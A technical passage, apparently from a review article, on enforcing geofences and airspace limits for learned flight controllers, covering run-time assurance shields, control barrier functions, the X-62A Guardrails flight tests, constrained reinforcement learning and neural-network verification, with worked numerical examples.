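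Cutting the power would keep the parcel drone out of the prison's airspace, but the drone might fall on a street outside. Unlike a delivery drone, a crewed test aircraft has a better backup, a safety pilot on board who can take over. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a neural-network controller for a Learjet and a modified F-16. On both aircraft, exceeding certain limits transfers control to the safety pilot.

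Lazarus and colleagues used a simulated six-rotor drone to study when the switch should act. An ordinary autopilot flew the drone along a route inside a box-shaped volume, and random winds blew it out of the box on about a quarter of flights. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, which always ended the flight.

The researchers compared two switches for opening the parachute. The first opened it whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the boundary, so it treated a drone drifting along the boundary the same as one racing towards it. They trained the second by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for crossing the boundary and an adjustable penalty for opening the parachute. Its inputs were the distance to the boundary along each axis, the drone's velocity, the horizontal wind, and whether the parachute was already open. It scored "continue" and "deploy" by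 adding up the inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight, and chose the action with the higher score. The researchers chose this simple form so that engineers could read and check it.

The learned switch consistently gave a better balance between staying in the box and avoiding needless parachute landings. When training started from random weights, the switch opened the parachute on every flight, so the researchers first fitted the weights to flights that used the fixed distance.

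A learned switch adds machine learning to the module meant to keep a learned controller safe. This switch is small enough to inspect, but the experiments only measured how often it worked and did not prove that the drone would stay inside the boundary. The fixed distance has no such proof either, since a strong enough gust could carry the drone out before the parachute took effect.

### Limiting the command gradually

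Safeguard and the parachute switch do not intervene until a certain point, then take over completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a function *h* of the drone's state that stays non-negative as long as a breach can still be avoided.

For a drone flying at speed *v* straight towards a fence at distance *d*, with maximum braking *a*, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

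The second term is the stopping distance, so *h* is the room to spare. The shield limits how fast this room may shrink:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

Here *γ* is a gain that the designer chooses. With a gain of 1 per second, *h* may shrink at up to 40 metres per second when it is 40 metres, at up to 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres, and not at all when it is zero.

To turn this into a limit on the command, let *u* be the drone's acceleration towards the fence. The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the stopping distance grows at the rate *vu*/*a*. The condition is therefore −*v* − *vu*/*a* ≥ −*γh*, which rearranges to

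*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a gain of 1, the permitted acceleration is at most 5(*h*/20 − 1):

| Distance to the fence | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 m | 40 m | +5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network brakes at 1 metre per second squared when the drone is 50 metres away, the shield increases the braking to 2.5. If the network is already braking at 3, the shield changes nothing. At 30 metres the formula gives a required braking of 7.5, which is more than the drone can manage, so the drone can no longer avoid a breach by braking.

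A real drone has several commands and several limits, so the shield looks for the commands closest to the network's that satisfy the condition for every limit at once. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) write this as a small optimisation problem that the flight computer solves at each step.

The braking formula limits acceleration, so it doesn't apply directly to a network that sets motor speeds. For such a network, the designer has to chain several conditions together, one for each step linking motor speed to the drone's distance from the fence, and needs a more detailed model of the drone.

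A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so its barrier function has to describe turning instead of braking. At 30 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 92 metres, so it needs at least that much room to avoid a fence straight ahead. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) presents functions of this type that kept a simulated aircraft away from a fence and from other aircraft at the same time.

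### Guardrails on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. To their knowledge, this was the first such test on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

The model of the jet's motion has eight variables, which makes it hard to find a formula for *h*. The Guardrails system gets the value by simulation instead. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. The smallest margin to any limit during the predicted turn serves as *h*, as long as the jet can complete the turn within the simulated period.

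Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The backup's share *λ* is e^(−*βh*) while *h* is positive, and 1 once *h* reaches zero, where the designer chooses *β*. With *β* = 0.1, the share is 5 percent at a margin of 30, 37 percent at a margin of 10, and 100 percent at zero. The backup therefore takes over gradually, and the pilot regains control as the jet moves away from the limit.

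The jet flew 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 succeeded, including runs in which the pilot tried to break the limits.

In the geofence run, the pilot flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails began to bank the jet, which turned until it was parallel to the boundary. For roughly the next half-minute, the pilot tried to roll the jet towards the restricted side, but Guardrails had almost complete control by then and kept it parallel. In a later ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to violate a fence, a minimum altitude and a g-force limit at the same time, and the jet never crossed the fence or went below the minimum altitude.

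Guardrails kept its own commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force went outside that range by fractions of a g. The researchers had modelled the jet's response to a command as a simple lag, and the real response was more complicated. They suggest adding a margin or using a better model. If a g-force limit had been an airspace rule, this would have counted as a breach, even though Guardrails never issued a command outside the limits.

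A human pilot gave the commands in all these tests, although the X-62A can also fly under AI control. The theorem assumes little about where the commands come from, so in principle it also covers a neural network, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test. But a network might produce commands that no pilot would, such as very rapid reversals, and the jet's response to those could differ from the model in ways these tests did not reveal. The flights are therefore strong evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, but only indirect evidence that it works with a learned controller.

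The same group had earlier tested the method on a quadcopter, again with a human pilot. The fence was a box in the air, and the backup manoeuvre was to brake and move back from the edge. The drone stopped from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing the fence. At the braking rate used above, 5 metres per second squared, stopping from 100 kilometres per hour would take about 77 metres.

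### What a shield costs the mission

One objection is that a shield is designed for the worst case, so it will often override commands that would have caused no harm. For a delivery company, this would mean slower flights, longer routes and parcels returned undelivered.

The measured losses in performance from shielding vary widely. In the simulations by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded policies earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned faster. In the submarine game, the shield made no difference to performance. These results show that a shield need not reduce performance, but they come from simple tasks for which the researchers could write a good model.

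On the X-62A, Guardrails began to act quite far from the minimum altitude, which Singletary and colleagues describe as too conservative. The jet also bobbed gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A stronger correction near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The pilot could fly almost as usual away from the limits.

In the braking example, a drone has to fly up to the fence at 20 metres per second and stop there. With a gain of 1, it comes almost to rest about 0.2 seconds later than a drone that brakes at the last possible moment. With a gain of 0.25, the shield blocks any acceleration from 120 metres out, and the drone arrives about seven seconds later than the last-moment braker. A drone flying parallel to the fence loses no time with either gain, because its speed towards the fence is zero.

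How much an early intervention disrupts the flight depends most on the backup. Braking a little too early wastes a fraction of a second, but opening a parachute too early ends the delivery. The hexarotor's switch therefore had to balance safety against needless deployments, and a designer should reserve such drastic measures for cases in which milder ones have failed. With a mild backup and a reasonable model, the objection is fairly weak for a drone that only occasionally comes near a zone.

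It is stronger for a drone whose controller keeps steering towards the zone. In the Safeguard test at the road junction, the shield kept the drone from breaking the rule each time but didn't give the autopilot a better plan. The autopilot kept trying the same route, so the drone made no progress.

A learned component can even counteract its shield. Raguse and colleagues simulated an aircraft with a neural network that corrected for differences between the aircraft and its model, and a shield that kept the roll and pitch angles within 30 degrees. When the shield overrode a command, the aircraft departed from its expected motion. The network treated this as another model error and corrected for it more and more strongly, until its adjustments reached their maximum. The researchers solved the problem by including the shield's changes in the expected motion, so the network no longer counteracted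 them. A designer could also train a policy with the shield on, so that the policy learns to plan a route around the zone.

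## Training the controller to obey

A shield doesn't plan a route, so the best argument for training the controller to obey is that a policy that has learned the rules will turn the drone long before it reaches the geofence.

Suppose a square prison zone 400 metres across lies in the middle of the direct route for the six-kilometre parcel flight. A policy that aims for the corner of the zone from take-off flies only 14 metres farther than the straight line. A policy that flies up to the fence, stops and then follows it round flies 207 metres farther, and has to brake and speed up again. A policy that keeps steering into the fence never arrives. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes this as chattering, where the controller repeatedly issues commands that would break the limit and the shield blocks them, so the drone jerks about and makes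 little progress.

### Why a penalty is not a constraint

As the first section showed, a policy may breach a rule if it gains more reward elsewhere than the breach deducts. Even a large deduction can fail to prevent breaches if they are rare. Suppose a detour round a zone loses 30 points for time and battery, and a breach loses 1,000. A shortcut along the boundary loses no extra points, but on 2 percent of flights a gust pushes the drone into the zone. The shortcut's expected deduction is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 points, less than the detour's 30, so the policy takes the shortcut. Over 10,000 flights, it breaches the zone about 200 times while earning the highest reward available.

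Doubling the penalty to 2,000 points would fix this case, since the shortcut would then lose 40 points. But if a bigger zone required a detour that lost 50 points, the shortcut would again be the better choice. To set the penalty correctly, the designer would have to know how many points every detour loses and how likely every breach is, and the likelihood of a breach depends on a policy that doesn't exist yet. If the penalty is huge, the policy may learn to hardly fly at all.

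Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues measured both problems in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026). They trained policies to steer a quadcopter between four vertical cylinders, using different fixed weights for the obstacle penalty, and tested them on the same 10,240 simulated flights. They also trained one policy with a weight that adjusted itself during training.

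| Weight of the obstacle penalty | Flights that entered an obstacle | Flights that reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 99.2% | 100% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 67.9% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 19.4% |
| Adjusted during training | 0.4% | 100% |

The simulated drone could fly through a cylinder and continue to its goal, so the cylinders resemble no-fly zones more than solid obstacles such as trees.

A fixed penalty can still work in the scenes it was tuned for. In the same test, an older method with a differently shaped penalty reached every goal without entering any obstacles, although it stayed much farther from them than necessary. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of cylinders and moved them closer together, without retraining either policy, the older method reached the goal on 58.3 percent of flights and the policy with the self-adjusting weight on 99.0 percent.

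### A limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning takes breaches out of the reward and limits them separately. The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit *d*. Training then looks for the policy *π* that solves

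maximise *R*(*π*) subject to *C*(*π*) ≤ *d*

where *R* is the expected total reward and *C* is the expected cost. In the shortcut example, a flight with a breach could cost 1 and any other flight 0, with a limit of 0.01.

The Lagrangian method, which Zhang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both use, converts this problem back into one with a price, but lets the training program set the price. The policy tries to maximise

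*R*(*π*) − *λ*(*C*(*π*) − *d*)

The multiplier *λ* is the number of points a breach currently costs. After each batch of flights, the program updates it:

new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + *η*(*c* − *d*))

Here *c* is the average cost in the batch and *η* is a step size. The penalty weight rises when breaches exceed the limit and falls when they are below it.

With *λ* = 1,000 and *η* = 60,000, the policy takes the shortcut, and 2 percent of flights breach the zone. The first update raises *λ* to 1,000 + 60,000 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 1,600. The shortcut now loses 32 points and the detour 30, so the policy switches to the detour and the breaches stop. The second update lowers *λ* to 1,600 + 60,000 × (0 − 0.01) = 1,000, so the shortcut again loses fewer points than the detour.

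With steps this large, training would keep cycling without settling, and Tan and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods are prone to overshooting and oscillation. Smaller steps would bring the multiplier close to 1,500, where both routes lose 30 points. The best policy under the limit takes the shortcut on half of its flights, because 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is exactly the limit. A policy will breach the rules as often as the limit allows if doing so increases its reward.

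### What an average limit still allows

A limit of 0.01 breaches per flight permits about 100 breaches in 10,000 flights. It doesn't restrict where they happen, so all 100 could be over the same prison.

Setting the limit to zero causes trouble in training because the average cost can't be negative, so the multiplier can never fall. Every breach, even one caused by a freak gust, raises it permanently, and the policy may end up as overcautious as the one trained with a weight of 32. Training batches can also miss rare breaches. If one flight in 10,000 breaches a zone, a batch of 256 flights contains no breach about 97 percent of the time. Even a long test without a breach only puts an upper bound on the breach rate.

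The choice of average matters too. Zhang and colleagues limit the average cost per time step. If every step inside a zone has a cost of 1, a drone that spends 5 seconds of a 400-second flight inside has an average cost of 0.0125. The same incursion on an 800-second flight gives half that average, so a policy could lower its average cost by spending more time outside the zone.

Zhang and colleagues set the cost at 1 for a collision or a severe boundary violation. They add a smaller charge that grows as the drone gets too close to an obstacle, so that training has a signal before anything goes wrong. One network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. The underlying algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. They added their improvements one at a time and measured how often the drone crossed a simulated forest, 40 metres square,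 without a collision:

| Training method | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 83.6% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| + better processing of laser readings | 86.7% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| + cost limit | 96.9% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| + practice in easier forests first | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.5% |

In the densest forest, the cost limit accounts for about 20 of the 34 percentage points gained, which is good evidence that counting costs separately helps. However, about one flight in 18 still failed there, and success fell further when the drone's maximum speed exceeded 8 metres per second. All the flights were simulated, and the policy avoided objects its laser could detect rather than legal zones.

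### Limiting the worst moment

Tan and colleagues chose a constraint that depends mainly on the worst moment of a flight. They calculate a cost *c* for each step from the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is close to 1 when the drone touches the obstacle, falls quickly as the drone moves away, and never exceeds 2. They combine the costs of the *T* steps like this:

flight cost = (1/*κ*) log[(e^(*κc*₁) + … + e^(*κc*_T)) / *T*]

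A small *κ* gives roughly the ordinary average, and a large one gives roughly the maximum. They used 20. If a flight has 299 steps with a cost of 0.1 and one step with a cost of 1, the ordinary average is 0.10, but this formula gives 0.71. That exceeds their limit of 0.35, which corresponds to a clearance of about 26 centimetres.

Tan and colleagues checked how well each measure separates flights that hit something from flights that don't. In a random pair with one flight of each kind, the new measure is higher for the colliding flight 99.8 percent of the time, while the total cost is higher only 69.7 percent of the time. They also tested a method that limits the total cost, but the limit was hard to set. With a strict limit, the method reached only 10.3 percent of its goals, and with a loose one it entered an obstacle on 92.75 percent of flights.

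Unlike ordinary trial and error, the training uses a differentiable simulator, which can calculate exactly how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the flight. A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, training keeps returning to policies that meet the limit almost exactly.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will meet the limit on new flights. In the 10,240 tests, the average flight cost was 0.57, well above the limit of 0.35, probably because every test flight had an obstacle in its way. About 45 flights entered an obstacle. A batch can also meet the limit despite an occasional bad flight, because the researchers combined the flight costs using the same formula with *κ* = 5, which gives a result closer to an ordinary average. If 255 flights have a cost of 0.3 and one has a cost of 1, the batch cost is 0.32, which is within the limit.

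This policy also flew a real quadcopter without further training. A motion-capture system supplied most of the position data. The policy received the cylinders only as a list of positions and sizes, and physical objects stood in roughly the same places. On a course of 12 legs, the drone reached every goal but entered a cylinder once, by up to 8 centimetres, which would have been a breach if the cylinders had been no-fly zones.

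### A planner for no-fly zones and slow zones

*Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* (Gong and Chang, 2025) deals directly with airspace rules. Its simulated drone collects data from ground devices in an area 500 metres square. It must stay out of no-fly zones, slow from 10 to 5 metres per second over residential zones to limit noise, avoid buildings and other drones, and land before its battery runs out.

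The policy network was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from stored experience as well as from new flights. When a building, a no-fly zone or another drone comes within the drone's 20-metre observation range, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, sets the velocity instead of the policy network. These steps are added to the stored experience, so the policy can learn from them.

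In the problem statement, both zone rules are strict constraints that apply at every moment, but in the reward they become penalties. The drone earns 8 points for a step in which it collects data and loses 0.4 for a step inside a no-fly zone, so one step of data collection offsets 20 steps inside the zone. It loses 0.3 points per step when flying over a residential zone at 7.5 metres per second.

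Gong and Chang report that plain SAC sometimes broke the residential speed limit, while their combined method had very few violations and always landed in time. Training got worse when the language model made the decisions on a random 30 to 50 percent of steps. They usefully count speed violations separately, which few studies of learned flight do. But they count flights into no-fly zones together with collisions, so their results don't show how often the drone entered a zone.

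All the test flights took place in a two-dimensional simulation. On a real drone, the language model would have to answer quickly, because at 10 metres per second the drone crosses its 20-metre observation range in two seconds.

### Zones the policy has never seen

An authority may create a zone after training ends, so the policy needs the current zones as input rather than a memorised map. Training has to include many different zone layouts, or the network may learn to ignore that input.

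The policy's input can be a list of zones. Gong and Chang give it one corner, the length and the width of each zone, which works for rectangles. Tan and colleagues use cylinders, each described by five numbers, including its radius and its distance from the drone. The same small network processes each cylinder in turn, and the policy receives the average and the maximum of the results. It can therefore handle any number of cylinders in any order, which allowed Tan and colleagues to train with four and test with eight.

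The policy's ability to reach the goal transferred much better than its ability to stay out of the cylinders. With four cylinders, 95 percent of flights kept the drone's centre at least 1.8 centimetres outside every cylinder. With eight, the worst 5 percent of flights went at least 19 centimetres inside one, although 99 percent of flights still reached the goal. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input, which amounts to adding a buffer.

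Legal zones are often polygons, and a policy trained on circles has no way to receive a polygon. The policy in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) receives, for each nearby object, the remaining distance to the safety margin and the direction away from the object. These inputs could work for any shape, and for a polygon a program could calculate both from the signed distance. The policy was trained with three drones and had no collisions in simulated teams of up to eight. In random layouts, collisions occurred in less than 1 percent of test runs with up to 16 drones and in 3.3 percent with 20. But the drones sensed only objects within 3 metres, so the policy can't plan a route round a prison in advance.

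A picture map would show the whole zone. The program divides the area around the drone into cells and marks each one open or closed. Coarse cells let the picture cover more ground but hide detail. With 25-metre cells, the 24-metre corridor between two buffered sites in the earlier example could disappear. The picture also needs an extra layer for times, or the policy gets no warning that a zone will close in two minutes.

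In action masking, a shield lets the policy choose only from a list of allowed actions, so the policy doesn't need to have learned to avoid a forbidden zone. If the policy gives "straight on" a probability of 50 percent, "left" 30 and "right" 20, and straight on leads into the zone, the shield sets that probability to zero and scales the others up to 60 and 40 percent. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, class this as preemptive shielding.

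A mask works for new zones because the shield recalculates it from the current map. But it needs a list of separate actions, so it doesn't suit a network that outputs continuous velocities. It also doesn't plan a route. A drone that flies into the open end of a U-shaped zone will stay out of the closed airspace but may wander inside the U until its battery runs low.

### Training with the shield switched on

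A mask or shield can also be active during training, which makes it possible to train on a real drone without wrecking it. In simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, policies trained with a shield broke the limits on about 0.2 percent of training steps, compared with 67 to 83 percent for policies trained without one. Researchers disagree about how the shield affects what the policy learns. If the shield corrects every mistake, the policy may never learn to avoid them.

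Hamilton and colleagues tested this with an ablation study, removing one component at a time to see what each contributed. They trained 880 agents with different algorithms, types of shield and random starting conditions, then tested them with the shield on and off. They concluded that training with a shield always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it.

Hamilton and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. Some studies had given only the shielded learners easier starting positions, or had tuned only the safe method. After the team corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared, which is a reason to be cautious about any single comparison in this field.

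Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that dependence varies with the reward. They made a simulated quadcopter follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted box, so that a policy that tracked the path perfectly would break the rule. Some policies lost points whenever the shield corrected them:

reward = tracking score − *α* × (size of the correction)²

The highest possible total tracking score, without the penalty, was 250.

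| Training | Score with the shield | Score without the shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Shield, *α* = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Shield, *α* = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Shield, *α* = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Shield, *α* = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the policy relied on the shield so heavily that it could barely fly without it, while with a larger penalty it scored equally well with the shield on or off. But the score measures tracking, and every policy in the study broke the limits once the shield was off, including those trained with large penalties. The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, with the shield on. The best policy trained with the shield scored 20 percent higher than one trained without a shield or a penalty, but only 1.5 percent higher than one trained without a shield and penalized for breaking limits.

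Many researchers reply that a controller's dependence on its shield doesn't matter if the shield stays on in flight. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same shield in training and operation essential, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. In *FAITH* (2026), removing the shield from training lowered performance and slightly reduced safety. In a quadcopter test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the drone's deviation roughly tripled without the shield, and changing the reward did not make up for it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a shield need not limit how good the final policy can be.

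These results strongly support training with the shield if it will also be on in flight. But a policy that depends on the shield is still a safety concern, because shields can fail. Suppose the shield fails on one flight in 1,000. If the policy alone would breach a zone on 2 percent of flights, both fail on about 2 flights in 100,000. If the policy has become dependent and would breach a zone on 98 percent of flights, both fail on about 98 in 100,000, and the policy adds almost no protection. A designer can find out which case applies by testing the policy in simulation with the shield off, even if the drone is meant to fly only with it on.

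### Crediting the action the drone flew

Part of the dependence comes from how the training program keeps records. In the braking example from the previous section, a drone flying at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from the fence, may not accelerate towards it. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, 3 or 5 metres per second squared, the shield reduces it to zero. The drone then flies safely and receives its reward.

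If the program records that the policy chose 5 and did well, it credits a dangerous action with the result of a safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Since all three proposals earn the same reward, training also doesn't steer the policy toward the mildest. If the program instead records zero, the action the drone actually flew, it credits the safe action.

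Some algorithms can't use this remedy. PPO, for example, has to record the proposed action because its updates use the probability the current policy gave that action. For such algorithms, the usual solution is the penalty for corrections, which makes a proposal of 5 worse than a proposal of 1. Markgraf and colleagues report that a penalty proportional to the correction often works better than a constant one.

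Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated drones to cross paths among four obstacles with a shield on, then tested them without it. A policy trained with SAC collided in 98.3 percent of test runs, compared with 8.0 percent for a policy trained with a method that learns only from the actions flown. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so how they credit actions may not explain the whole gap.

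With 16 drones, both policies collided in every run. A working shield keeps drones out of dangerous positions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to get out of one. Gadipudi and colleagues created these examples by placing simulated drones close to obstacles or each other, without flying them there. They recorded the shield's response to each position and trained the policy to copy it. Combined with learning from flown actions, this reduced collisions to zero in 300 runs with three drones and to 7 percent with 16. They then flew up to five Crazyflies at once without a shield. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

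They also proved a limit on how far such a policy can stray when the drone follows velocity commands immediately. Suppose the policy never approaches a boundary more than 0.5 metres per second faster than the shield would allow. With a gain of 1 per second, the drone then goes at most 0.5 metres past its safety margin, however long it flies, so a buffer wider than that would prevent a breach. It is hard to show that the excess stays below 0.5 metres per second everywhere the drone might go, because training measures it only at the positions it samples.

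## Proving that a neural network stays out of a zone

Formal verification also covers the positions that sampling misses. A verification tool takes a region of starting states, computes everywhere the drone could be after each step, and checks whether any of those places lies inside a zone. If none does, no starting state in the region leads the drone into a zone.

Verification matters most for rare failures. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, simulated a quadcopter that a small network steered along a planned path past an obstacle. In a million random simulations, the drone hit the obstacle seven times. At that rate, a test of 10,000 flights has a 93 percent chance of finding no collisions. The verification tool flagged the risk with a single calculation. Such flags can be false alarms, but the seven collisions confirmed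 this one.

### Reachable sets

The basic object is the reachable set, which contains all the states a drone could be in after a given time, from a given set of starting states. Suppose a drone is flying towards a fence and is somewhere between 9 and 11 metres from it. Its network has a single neuron, which reads the distance *d* and commands a speed towards the fence of

speed = max(0, 0.5*d* − 1)

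This is the layer formula from the first section with *W* = 0.5 and *b* = −1. Here *A* is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is one of the most common choices. Each step lasts one second, and the drone follows the command exactly.

The simplest way to compute the reachable set is to treat distance and speed as independent. If the distance is between 9 and 11 metres, the speed is between 3.5 and 4.5 metres per second. The shortest possible distance one second later is therefore 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 metres, and the longest is 11 − 3.5 = 7.5 metres. The tool then repeats the calculation from this new range:

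| Time | Distance and speed treated as independent | True distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 9 to 11 m | 9 to 11 m |
| 1 s | 4.5 to 7.5 m | 5.5 to 6.5 m |
| 2 s | 1.75 to 6.25 m | 3.75 to 4.25 m |
| 3 s | −0.375 to 6.25 m | 2.875 to 3.125 m |

At the third step the range includes negative distances, so the tool reports a possible breach, even though the drone is still almost 3 metres from the fence. The error began in the first step, when the calculation combined the nearest starting position, 9 metres, with the highest speed, 4.5 metres per second. The network commands that speed only at 11 metres. At 9 metres it commands 3.5 metres per second, which leaves the drone 5.5 metres from the fence.

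A verification tool can compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the drone can reach and possibly some that it can't. If this set doesn't overlap the zone, the drone can't enter it, but if the set does overlap, the tool can't tell whether the drone would enter. Computing the exact set is usually intractable for a network that controls a moving vehicle, so researchers focus much of their effort on tightening the over-approximation.

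One remedy is to track how the quantities depend on each other. While the speed is positive, the next distance is *d* − (0.5*d* − 1) = 0.5*d* + 1. A tool that carries this formula forward, instead of a pair of numbers, gets 0.125*d* + 1.75 after three steps. For starting distances of 9 to 11 metres, this formula gives the true range.

If *d* is between 1 and 5 metres, 0.5*d* − 1 changes sign at 2 metres, where the ReLU bends, so a single formula no longer gives the speed. Many tools then enclose the speed between two straight lines. Here it is at least 0.5*d* − 1 and at most 0.375*d* − 0.375, so the next distance is between 1 and 3.5 metres, which again matches the true range. Treating distance and speed as independent intervals would give −0.5 to 5 metres. The lines still leave some slack, because at 2 metres the network commands a speed of zero but the upper line allows 0.375. This slack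 adds up over hundreds of neurons and a hundred steps.

Tools can also split the starting region and check each piece separately, a method called branch and bound. If the tool splits the range above at 10 metres, even the crude interval method gives a minimum distance of 1.25 metres from the fence after three seconds, and the false alarm disappears. But the number of pieces rises quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each variable once gives 64 pieces for a drone model with six variables and 4,096 for one with twelve.

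A tool can also work backwards from the zone to find the states that could lead into it. In the example, a drone more than 2 metres away is still more than 2 metres away after the next step, and a drone at 2 metres or less doesn't move, so no drone outside the fence can cross it, however many steps it takes. Working backwards is hard for real networks, partly because many inputs can produce the same output, just as every distance below 2 metres produces a speed of zero here. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combined forward and backward calculations and clearly outperformed earlier methods on standard test problems.

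### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Much of this field grew out of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design relied on a very large lookup table, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that could prove statements about these networks. Each ReLU in a network either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, which lets it skip most combinations. Its checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

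A typical requirement was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This covers one piece of advice at one moment, so meeting it doesn't prove that a series of turns will keep the aircraft apart. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran added the motion of both aircraft to the analysis and found that an early compressed prototype was unsafe. Some encounters ended in a collision even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight. A proof that a drone stays out of a no-fly zone must also account for the drone's motion as well as its individual commands.

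Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verification tools on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools. Four sets of problems are close to flight control:

| Problem set | What a tool had to decide | Proved | Refuted | Tools that solved all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
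| ACAS Xu | whether single pieces of advice meet a requirement | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| Safety certificates | whether a learned safety function is valid in every state | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Quadrotor stability | whether a network keeps a drone stable | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| Aircraft taxiing | whether a network stays close to a simpler formula | 59 | 1 | 9 |

"Refuted" means that a tool found an input for which the requirement fails, which is often as useful to a designer as a proof.

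The ACAS Xu problems that once took days now have a time limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved all 186. But only two tools solved all 80 quadrotor problems, and the others proved none. The quadrotor moves in only two dimensions, and a small network replaces its equations of motion to make the problem easier for the tools.

A network's size is only part of what makes it hard to verify. In the same competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those problems involve slight changes to an image that passes through the network once. In flight, each output of the network changes its next input, so any overestimate of the possible outputs at one step carries over into the next.

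Tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second, had none on the main set of problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. A false counterexample is easy to expose, because anyone can run the input through the network. A false proof is more dangerous, because it may go unnoticed until someone finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

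### Verified quadcopter controllers

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) verifies a quadcopter network whose six inputs give the drone's position and velocity. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and about 1,400 parameters, compared with 18 million in Lee's forest policy. Entesari and Fazlyab trained it to imitate a planning program that flies to a target between two spherical obstacles, then computed the drone's reachable sets over ten steps, or one second of flight.

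The network uses a smooth function instead of a ReLU, so the tool can use its slope and curvature. For any input within a distance *ε* of a chosen point, the output is at most

*f* + *gε* + ½*cε*² + ⅙*Lε*³

Here *f* is the output at the chosen point, *g* is the slope there and *c* is the largest upward curvature (or zero if there is none). *L* is an upper limit on how fast the curvature can change. When the tool halves a region, the last term shrinks to an eighth of its size, so repeated splitting quickly gives a tight bound.

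The new method needed about 120,000 pieces and ran in 109 seconds, compared with about 908,000 pieces and 320 seconds for a method that used only the slope. When Entesari and Fazlyab required ten times the precision, the new method was only slightly faster, taking 531 seconds instead of 555.

One second is short for a flight towards a fence, because a drone that flies at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs three seconds to stop. In the model, the drone immediately achieves the tilt and thrust that the network commands, so the result doesn't cover the lower layers of the autopilot, which have to produce that tilt.

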